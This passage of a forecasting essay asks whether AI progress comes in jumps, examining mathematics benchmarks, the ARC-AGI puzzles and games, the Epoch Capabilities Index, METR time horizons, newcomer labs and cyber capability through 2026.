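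A neglected problem can therefore be solved through the general route without anyone concentrating much effort on it. Once a widely useful system improves enough, a small team can adapt it, and people who watch only the neglected problem see a sudden gain. Forecasters needed to ask how quickly general models were improving, as well as whether a laboratory would build an Olympiad program.

By 2025, mathematics was no longer neglected. Developers of reasoning models trained them heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. OpenAI and DeepMind announced equal Olympiad scores within days of each other, and a year later several companies' models had reportedly earned full marks. When competitors catch up this quickly, the field is crowded, even if only a few people at each company prepare for the Olympiad.

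The route also affects what the bet implies about the future. Christiano had written that a gold might raise his estimate of a very abrupt transition to advanced AI from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends on engineering effort and which problems people choose to work on, rather than on gradual scaling. That reasoning applies best to a specialised system like AlphaProof, and less to a gold from general models, whose developers had been scaling up training and runtime compute for years. He had also expected to raise his estimate for transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and that change doesn't depend on the route.

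### FrontierMath Tier 4

The most recent large gain came on much harder problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the FrontierMath problems from mathematicians and put the 50 hardest in Tier 4. A specialist could need weeks for one of them, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 and 48 per cent in May 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

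Epoch AI changed the test between the last two scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) presents a corrected set of 43 problems, released after an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key can mark a correct solution as wrong, so some of the rise from 48 to 97.6 per cent may come from the corrections.

A simple calculation puts a limit on this effect. Suppose that 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had errors and that every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. A perfect model could then have scored only 58 per cent, and the score of 48 per cent would have been 83 per cent of the maximum. The assumption is extreme because the 42 per cent covers all tiers and not every error changes the answer. The next table compares this case with the published scores. It also includes log-odds (the logarithm of the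 ratio of solved to unsolved problems), which give more weight to gains near the top of the scale.

| Way of counting | Months of earlier progress gained from May to September 2026 | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Published percentages | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Log-odds of the published percentages | 13 | 9 |
| Original scores as shares of a possible 58 per cent | 2 | −2 |

The September score was at most nine months ahead of trend. As with EfficientZero, earlier progress had been so fast that even an enormous practical change gave only a small lead over the trend. However, the earlier rate is based on only two scores, and there was no trend before July 2025.

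The phrase "research-level" also covers a wide range of difficulty. When the 2026 Olympiad results came out, Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) cited a recent study in which every advanced model tested scored below 10 per cent on 25 unpublished research problems. Those tests show that a high score on one set of hard problems need not carry over to another, though they came before GPT-6 Astra's release and so don't show its limits.

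### What produced the gains

For earlier reasoning models, OpenAI published enough to give a rough idea of what caused the gains. On the 2024 AIME, an American qualifying contest for the Olympiad, its general model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and its first reasoning model, o1, 74 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring method raised it to 93 per cent. Repeated attempts therefore added 19 points to o1's 62-point gain over GPT-4o. That 62-point gain reflects both a better training method and more runtime compute, because o1 writes a much longer chain of steps before each answer.

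The scores on Tier 4 don't allow even this rough division. Running the best model from May on the corrected set would isolate the effect of the corrections. Scores at several fixed budgets would show how much GPT-6 Astra gained from runtime compute. The contribution of targeted work would be harder to measure, because that requires records of how much training focused on mathematics and how many people worked on it. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so a separate score on the problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI would be particularly useful.

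The Olympiad results have the same gap. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough to compare the size of their models, their computing power or their number of attempts. A company could report the same 42 points whether it ran a model once or ran it thousands of times and had a program select the best proof. The public scores show that AI systems improved greatly at mathematics between 2024 and 2026, but not how much of the improvement came from targeted work, runtime compute or better general models.

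In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the sign Carl Shulman named was a sharp break in the loss caused by a local discovery rather than by larger inputs, and these results don't match it. Several companies reached similar Olympiad scores at nearly the same time, and their runtime compute had grown along with their scores. Training models to reason may well have been an important discovery, but competitors soon used it too.

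Scores on hard problems can also jump while the error rate per step falls smoothly. If a solution takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes about 21 per cent of solutions. At 99 per cent per step, it completes about 74 per cent. Shulman asked for a break in the loss itself, which can't be inferred from the percentage of problems solved.

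## ARC-AGI: a little-studied benchmark that gained prizes and laboratory attention

Few research groups worked on Olympiad mathematics until DeepMind and OpenAI took it up. The ARC-AGI puzzles were another little-studied test of AI. Their organisers recorded the prize money, the number of teams and the cost of the main results, so one can compare the scores with effort as well as time.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

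François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. He hoped to draw some researchers away from building systems that beat people at tests of skill.

His collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 handmade puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. In this invented example, numbers stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows.

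| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 2 0 |
| Second example | 3 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 3 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 4 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 4 | ? |

In both examples, the coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 / 5 0 4. The rule "move everything down two rows" fits only the first example.

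A program can't prepare by storing answers, because every ARC-AGI puzzle follows a different rule and gives only about three examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that the puzzles also require no language and no knowledge beyond what young children have. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the 100 private puzzles used to score the contests, while the language model GPT-3 scored 0 on a public set.

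### Scores against time and prize money

The website Kaggle hosted the first contest in 2020. It lasted three months, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 913 teams competed for $20,000. The winner solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1 per cent. Two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, offered $100,000 each, and the best score rose to 33 per cent.

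In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which offered over $1 million, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85 per cent. No team reached that score. MindsAI scored highest, with 55.5 per cent, but didn't publish its code, so first prize went to a team with 53.5 per cent. By then Chollet and colleagues knew of seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding working on the puzzles, and several large companies had started internal projects.

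| Contests | Prize money offered | Total offered so far | Teams | Best private score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 913 | 20 |
| 2022 and 2023 | $200,000 | $220,000 | – | 33 |
| 2024 | About $1 million | About $1.2 million | 1,430 | 55.5 |

Progress on ARC-AGI accelerated about fivefold, from 4.3 points a year between 2020 and 2023 to 22.5 points in 2024. The gain per doubling of the total prize money on offer rose much less, by a factor of 2.4, from 3.8 points before 2024 to 9.1 points in 2024. Prize money is a crude measure of effort, since organisers never paid out most of the 2024 total. But it also leaves out what startups and large companies spent, so a fuller count might reduce the acceleration further.

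The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, but as in protein prediction, few of their members can have worked on the problem full-time. Their methods also had room to improve. Chollet and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the private puzzles were each solved by at least one team, although a program combining all the entries would still have had to choose two answers per puzzle. By 2024 one contestant had reached 40 per cent with the brute-force approach that scored 20 per cent in 2020.

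Two newer methods produced most of the best scores in 2024. One was test-time training, in which a program trains a language model further on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI had started using it in 2023, so the $1 million prize helped spread the method but didn't prompt its invention. For the other, Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, tested them on the examples and had the model correct the most promising ones.

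GPT-4o solved 5 per cent of the puzzles when asked directly and 43 per cent in Greenblatt's system. The model was the same, so the 38-point gain came from his method and extra runtime compute. The direct score had made general models look much further from solving the puzzles than they were, because so few people had tried to improve their results.

More computing power by itself did little to raise contestants' scores. Kaggle entries could use about $10 worth of computation, and the best scored 55.5 per cent. A second leaderboard allowed up to $10,000, and its best entry scored 53.6 per cent. The two leaderboards used different sets of 100 hidden puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

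### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for o3, a new reasoning model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the hidden puzzles at about $26 each when it generated six solutions per puzzle. With 1,024 solutions per puzzle and about 172 times the computation, it solved 87.5 per cent at $4,560 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve them.

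These costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3 and ARC Prize later recalculated them using another model's price. Willison noted at the time, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, that the original figure for the cheaper setting was $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

The next table shows how far o3 was ahead of trend, taking MindsAI's 55.5 per cent as the previous record.

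| Earlier trend | Points a year | o3 at $26 a puzzle, years ahead | o3 at $4,560 a puzzle, years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

None of these leads reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but o3's does if one counts only general language models. Those models had gone from 0 to 5 per cent in four years, or 1.25 points a year, before o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 18 per cent. At the earlier rate, o3's gain over o1-preview equals 46 years of progress. Christiano's rule of counting everyone who is trying to improve the same result supports using the smaller figures in the table, because specialised programs had been well ahead of language models since 2020.

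Chollet attributed o3's result to a new kind of model. He argued that earlier language models retrieve stored patterns, while o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning to build a new procedure for each puzzle, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. He also wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4" and get the same results. Yet earlier that month he and his colleagues had estimated that Greenblatt's GPT-4o system could reach 85 per cent by writing about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. Nobody tested that extrapolation. If it was right, the older model with a good search could have reached a comparable score, but at several times the $456,000 cost of o3's more expensive run.

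The effect of targeted training is harder to assess. OpenAI said that it had trained the o3 tested in December on 300 of the public training puzzles (75 per cent), and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The training could account for part of o3's lead over o1-preview. It is a weaker explanation for the lead over the contestants, who also trained on public puzzles and often on large numbers of artificial ones. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, so tests of that version can't settle the question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* adds that the December test used close to the maximum runtime compute.

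Between the end of 2023 and December 2024, the best score rose from 33 to 75.7 per cent. Contestants made 22.5 points of that gain before OpenAI announced o3's results, and o3 added the other 20.2. The two steps are almost exactly equal in log-odds. As a rough estimate, the end of neglect therefore explains about half of the rise, and perhaps more, since o3's gain also reflects targeted training and far more runtime compute than Kaggle allowed. But the contestants' gain did not come from effort alone, because their methods relied on language models that didn't exist in 2020.

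Later results support both explanations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the newest language models did poorly on the 2019 puzzles when they couldn't reason before answering, so training in reasoning clearly mattered. But very small specialised models have improved too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained and ran in just over four hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde used a single gaming card for an hour and a half.

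An H100 is about eight times as fast at this kind of arithmetic as the best Nvidia processor at the start of 2020. Cognizant's computation would therefore have taken about a day and a half on the older processor, so hardware did not hold contestants back. However, both small models solved public puzzles. Their developers could try many designs on those puzzles before choosing one, so the scores may be lower on private puzzles.

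### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set in the same format in March 2025. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the old ones. This time researchers took an interest from the start. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) announced another $1 million in prizes, and 1,455 teams entered in the first year. The best team, from Nvidia, solved 24 per cent of the puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

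General models improved far more. Their best score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025, 84.6 per cent in February 2026 and 92.5 per cent in July. It rose by an average of 9 points a month in the first nine months and by less than 2 a month afterwards. Gains in percentage points must shrink near 100 per cent, but progress in log-odds also slowed, to less than a third of the earlier rate. This would fit with developers having made the easy gains as soon as they started paying attention. The slowdown could also be because a few of the remaining puzzles are ambiguous. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives such ambiguity as a reason for allowing two attempts.

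There is some evidence that the models had trained on this kind of puzzle. In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC-AGI colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that the training data included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. It believes that developers, intentionally or not, had trained leading models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer really new.

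A developer can cheaply train a model for ARC-AGI by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the answers with a program, and using the correct solutions as training examples. A model's knowledge of the puzzles' colours does not prove that it had such targeted training. The public puzzles and code for displaying them had been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages.

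### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and receives no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize made the private games different from the 25 public ones so that practising on the public ones would help less.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each completed level it is

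min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where h is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and a is the system's number. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run once it has used five times the human number. Because of the squaring, a fourfold gain in efficiency can raise the score sixteenfold, so scores on this benchmark rise more abruptly than the ability they measure.

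The best model at launch scored 0.50 per cent. The record was 30.16 per cent by late July and 62.7 per cent in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra was about three months ahead of the March-to-July trend by AI Impacts' method, but exactly on trend when the scores are converted to log-odds. As with FrontierMath, though, that trend is based on only two earlier scores, and the first was almost zero.

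Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same private games when it ran in a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model kept only its recent moves and its own short notes, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn.

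The second set-up, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | $26,098 | 98.6 per cent | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8 per cent | $40,705 | 99.9 per cent | $18,817 |
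| None | 35.2 per cent | $49,791 | 96.7 per cent | $23,457 |

With reasoning switched off, Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On these games, keeping track of what had already happened mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Standard score is the right one for measuring a trend, because the March and July scores also came from that harness. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made this mistake too.

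### Neglected on the first day

When a benchmark comes out, hardly anyone has worked on it, even if the AI industry is spending heavily. If outside developers had put two person-years into ARC-AGI-3 before its launch, and one company then assigned five people to it for a year, the total effort on the benchmark would rise by 1.8 doublings. That is more than DeepMind added in Go, assuming all Go programmers had shared their work. The company's total spending would hardly change. A new benchmark is therefore a neglected problem for a short time, and a fast early rise in scores may only show that developers have noticed it.

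The two settings that OpenAI changed are a small example of how a score can jump once someone looks at why it is low. Two employees, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, wrote the account of what went wrong in GPT-5.6 Sol's games. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, without any change to the model. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

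Systems also reached high scores much faster on each successive version. The first set of puzzles was five years old before any system solved half of it. ARC-AGI-2 took at most eleven months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six. However, ARC Prize had published three preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, so developers had more time than the launch date suggests. Either growing attention or faster progress in general models could explain this pattern.

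The main objection is that general models also improve on tests that nobody has prepared them for. ARC Prize designed the third version to limit such preparation. It gives every model the same short prompt, keeps the scored games private and ranks systems with hand-built strategies on a separate leaderboard. In tests before the launch, one such strategy raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Strategies of that kind are therefore unlikely to explain a high average over 55 private games.

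Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April 2026 that Chollet expected any rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 to represent real progress. When the rise came, ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it was AGI. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It also set a record on FrontierMath that month, and a project aimed only at video games would be unlikely to have improved its mathematics.

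On this evidence, general improvement is the more likely cause of most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, but targeted training remains possible. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and ARC Prize says it can discount such preparation only "to the extent possible". A cleaner test would compare older and newer models that developers had finished before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the games. If the newer models did better, preparation could not be the reason.

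The four scores at launch came close to such a test, but they were all between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, too low to show a trend. The share of levels completed, without the squared penalty for extra actions, would have been a more sensitive measure for those early models.

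## General-purpose models: is progress smooth where spending is heaviest?

A new benchmark starts out neglected, even when rich companies build the models tested on it. But several well-funded companies have competed for years to improve the overall ability of those models. If Christiano is right that crowded fields progress smoothly, the overall ability of general-purpose language models should improve smoothly.

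### How crowded the field is

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Within a year, nine other developers had released a model that Epoch AI scored at least as high: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines.

The lead also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, and o1 stayed longest, at just over three months. These figures slightly overstate the competition between companies, because a company often overtakes its own model. Of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4 in the Epoch AI data, nine took the lead from another company. All 17 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

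Spending on general-purpose models has exceeded spending in any of the earlier cases. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of that money pays for data centres that also serve other purposes. Training compute has also grown steadily. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 in 2020, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

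This field meets the crowding test proposed earlier, since it has at least five funded teams and rivals have caught up with each leader within about a year. A newcomer would need about $80 billion to add a tenth of a doubling to just the two years of investment above. A jump of ten years or more should therefore be very unlikely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor evidence for a long trend, because models tend to reach the maximum within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins dozens of them into one scale, using the framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, chosen so that

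expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the real results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Since different models take overlapping sets of tests, the calculation can compare two models that never took the same one. Only differences on the scale have a meaning, so Epoch fixes two points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

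A point on the index need not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as the step from 115 to 130. Converting points into years of progress assumes that points are roughly comparable across the scale. The index is also smooth partly because it averages over many tests, so a jump on one of them barely moves it.

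### The step to o1

The record was 130.0 after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which score 135.8 and 136.6 in data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026. The record had risen by 6.6 points in twelve weeks, the largest single step since GPT-4. The full version of o1 added another 6.0 points in December.

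The next table converts these gains into years ahead of trend, measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in each case.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Epoch's later rates | 14 to 15.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

At the slowest rate, o1-mini was two years ahead of trend, and at the fastest it was two to three months ahead, so whether o1 counts as a jump depends on which rate is used.

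The first row is based on a gain of only 3.8 points, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, records had been rising by 7.3 points a year and o1-mini was about eight months ahead. If it was at the top, the field had made no progress in fifteen months, and o1-mini's lead can't be converted into months. The period also begins with a model that led for a year, which makes later progress look slow.

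The last row has the opposite fault, because it uses the rate that o1 and its successors set, which nobody could have known in June 2024. It can show that o1 fits the later trend, but not that o1 was unsurprising. The middle row is the most reasonable, because it covers more than two years of models before o1, though few benchmark results exist for the oldest ones. o1-mini was about seven months ahead of the trend in that row.

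None of these figures comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is very high in such a fast-moving field. Even at the slowest rate, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required a score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

### A higher level and a faster rate

After a jump in level, progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point, whereas after a change in rate the distance from the old trend keeps growing. AI Impacts' formula is designed for jumps in level and can miss changes in rate, as it did with image recognition after AlexNet.

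Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and compared how well they predicted later scores. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

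In the Epoch AI update of September 2026, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for other models stood at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the other models' rate of 6 points a year. Reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year. Over two years, that added about 16 points more than the slower rate would have, which is more than three times the size of the jump.

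An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Its best estimate for the date of the change was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1, came out, and its 90 per cent range ended on 19 August, also before o1. But the analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could account for a sudden rise in level only by starting the steeper line earlier. The April date is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

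Progress has been very even since September 2024. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, and each lies within 2.2 points of the fitted line, or less than two months of progress. The line was fitted to those same models, so they match it somewhat more closely than they would have matched a forecast. Still, the gaps would not be this small if the field had large hidden jumps.

Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and tests, which makes newer scores harder to compare with the September data. GPT-4, for example, has 126 points in the September data but 122 on the chart at Globaia, a website that republishes the index. Globaia gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and raises the possibility of a one-off jump, but comparing the two charts doesn't show how far the model is from the September line.

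### Measuring by the length of tasks

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

On this measure, the first reasoning model, o1-preview, hardly stands out. Epoch AI lists METR's earlier results, which give horizons of 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 22 minutes for o1-preview in September. That is a quarter of a doubling in almost three months, slower than the old pace of one doubling every seven months. In October an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. Larger gains came later, with 39 minutes for o1, 91 for o3 and 137 for GPT-5. The same development can thus look like a jump on one broad measure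 and the start of a faster trend on another.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Epoch's analysis of the earlier results also found an acceleration, but a smaller one, with a 40 per cent faster rate from October 2024.

Estimates for individual models are also very uncertain. In the older data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a range from 109 to 1,225. The ends of that range are three and a half doublings apart, or ten months of progress at the faster rate, so a jump of half a year could easily go unnoticed. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, so the measure can't show whether progress jumped after that.

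### Money or method

Epoch estimates that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. These estimates are rough and cover only a few models, but they don't show compute growing faster around the time scores began to rise almost twice as fast, as it should have if money alone had caused the change.

Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, come close to isolating the effect of the method. V3, an ordinary language model released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index. R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released in January 2025, scores 139.7. According to Epoch AI, total training compute rose by only 18 per cent, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1. The gain of 6.6 points is the same as that from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. Some of it came from R1's greater use of runtime compute, which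 o1 also relies on.

When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, OpenAI called it its largest model, but it was not a reasoning model. It scores 137.6, only a point above the small o1-mini and five points below o1. Greater size still helped, since GPT-4.5 is two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, but did not produce the new rate of progress.

So the method probably started the acceleration, but it also gave companies new ways to spend money. Epoch AI notes that three changes arrived within a few months: developers used more compute at runtime, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. Each step from o1 to GPT-5 and beyond used more of at least one of these. A laboratory with little money could copy the first reasoning models but would have struggled to keep up that pace.

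Revenue may have helped pay for the faster trend. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of this growth came after the faster trend began, so revenue can't have started it. The growth rate also rose partly because the estimate combines companies growing at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's own rate had changed.

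The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch found it on three of four measures, and those three consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Scores on it followed a single straight line. This would be expected if progress sped up only where developers concentrated their training, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

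### What newcomers achieved

If the prior-effort argument is right, a newcomer to this field may improve very quickly itself but won't push the overall record far above trend. DeepSeek's models are a test of whether a developer that spends less can catch up or lead. R1's training took about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute and a seventh of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, yet R1 scores well above both. That amount of compute is small only by this industry's standards. V3's final training alone took about 115,000 GPU-days, some 80 times as many as the original AlphaGo, on much faster chips.

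The table shows how long after the trend line for reasoning models DeepSeek reached each score.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend line reached this score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | January 2025 | 5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | May 2025 | 7 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | July 2025 | 9 |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | December 2025 | 8 |

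DeepSeek came closest to the lead just after the new method appeared, when even the richest companies had put little work into it. As they invested more, DeepSeek fell further behind. This fits the prior-effort argument well, because a new method briefly makes part of a crowded field neglected again. DeepSeek may also have fallen behind because it had limited access to advanced chips or because its priorities changed.

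Rivals can catch up cheaply, but no Chinese company has taken the lead so far. Epoch AI reports that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It also reports that models whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to use have been about four months behind since January 2026.

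A rich newcomer such as xAI is the closest parallel to DeepMind's entry into Go. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its Grok-2 scored 130.8 in December 2024, ten points below the trend line, and its Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, two points below. That gain of 16 points in seven months was about twice the field's pace. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Both compute estimates are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, xAI's large budget brought it near the front without producing a jump beyond it.

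Meta's best model similarly rose from 133.0 in April 2025 to 152.6 a year later, after the company set up a new laboratory, but it was still seven points below the trend. Anyone who followed only Meta's or xAI's models would have seen a dramatic jump. The same investment in Go, where no rival was close, would have set a new record for the whole field.

### Neglected skills inside a crowded field

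Even a company that spends billions on general models can neglect a particular skill as thoroughly as a new benchmark, until it pays specialists to build training tasks for that skill. A jump in one skill would barely move the index, though scores on individual benchmarks such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply.

Breaking into computer systems may be such a skill. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the newest models were above its earlier trend on cybersecurity tasks. On the general index, every record in the first half of 2026 was within two points of its trend line, so cyber skill seems to have risen faster than general ability.

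There are also signs of the change outside the laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. This count is a poor measure of the models' skill, because it also depends on how many people use them to search and when organisations choose to publish. A model might have been able to find such flaws for months before anyone asked it to.

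Targeted training is a plausible cause. Cybersecurity, like mathematics, suits training by reward, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Companies also care about the skill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing.

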